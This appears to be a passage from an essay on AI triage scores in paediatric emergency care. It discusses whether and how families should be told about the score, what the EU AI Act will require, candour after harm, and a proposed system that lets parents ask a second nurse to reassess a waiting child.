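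Others favour more disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medico-legal review, recommends telling patients whenever AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Berz argues that a hospital may have to disclose a known weakness of the tool in a group the patient belongs to. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patient advocates wanted patients to be notified at the point of care, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add to their own work. A public health service may also owe people an answer on democratic grounds if most of them want to know, even if philosophers think the information unimportant. There seems to be room for more disclosure, since *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (Digital Health, 2026)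 reports a British survey in which only 10% of patients said they had been informed about AI in their care.

Hatherley argues persuasively against asking for consent at the triage desk. If a parent refused the score, the nurse would still have to place the child in the queue by some other method. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* also doubts that autonomy gives patients an unrestricted right to decide which aids a clinician may use, though it takes seriously patients' worry that nobody has validated a model for people like them.

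His arguments are weaker against a general notice. The comparison with a remembered lecture fails because a hospital's score affects the order of the whole queue and follows a rule that the hospital could publish. Parents who know about the score can also correct its mistakes. A mother who hears that the software uses medical records can mention that her son's are blank because the family has just moved. A sign and one sentence from the nurse would be enough: "The computer suggests how urgent this is, but I decide, so tell me if it's missing something."

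European law will require something similar. Once the postponed duties begin, Article 26 of the AI Act will oblige hospitals to inform people when a system listed in Annex III is used to help make decisions about them. The Act's separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system covers direct interaction, so it wouldn't normally apply to a score that only the nurse sees. Italy already requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

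Hospitals owe families more after care has caused harm. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) discusses the British duty to be open with patients about such harm, and names emergency triage among the uses of AI that complicate it. If the limp boy's parents ask why he waited, an honest answer includes the level the software recommended, what it could not take into account, and why the nurse accepted that level. The hospital can give this answer only if it kept a record of all three.

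### A parent's way to ask for another look

*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review that Gasparini and colleagues cite, covers 40 studies. None involved parents or patients in design or evaluation, and none tested a model in real-time paediatric care. Developers may therefore not know which signs parents notice first, or whether parents understand the explanations.

Parents need a way to ask for reassessment at the triage desk. Daniels and Sabin's account includes a right to challenge decisions, and a challenge to a triage level is useful only while the child is still waiting. Hospitals in England have been introducing a similar scheme for inpatients, Martha's Rule, which lets families request an urgent review from a separate clinical team. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021.

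An emergency department could give every family a card with a number to call or a button to press, and promise that a nurse other than the one who chose the triage level will come within ten minutes. The nurse would reassess the child, take new vital signs, and move her up the queue only if the findings justified it, so that parents could not get ahead of other families just by asking. If a fifth of 250 families a day asked once, and each recheck took five minutes, the rechecks would take a little over four hours of nursing time a day, which the hospital would have to provide before making the promise.

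Confident parents would probably press the button more often than others, so staff should also ask every waiting family the Melbourne hospital's question. The department should record each request, when a nurse came and what she decided, and include these records in its reviews, because a parent may have noticed something that both the nurse and the software missed.
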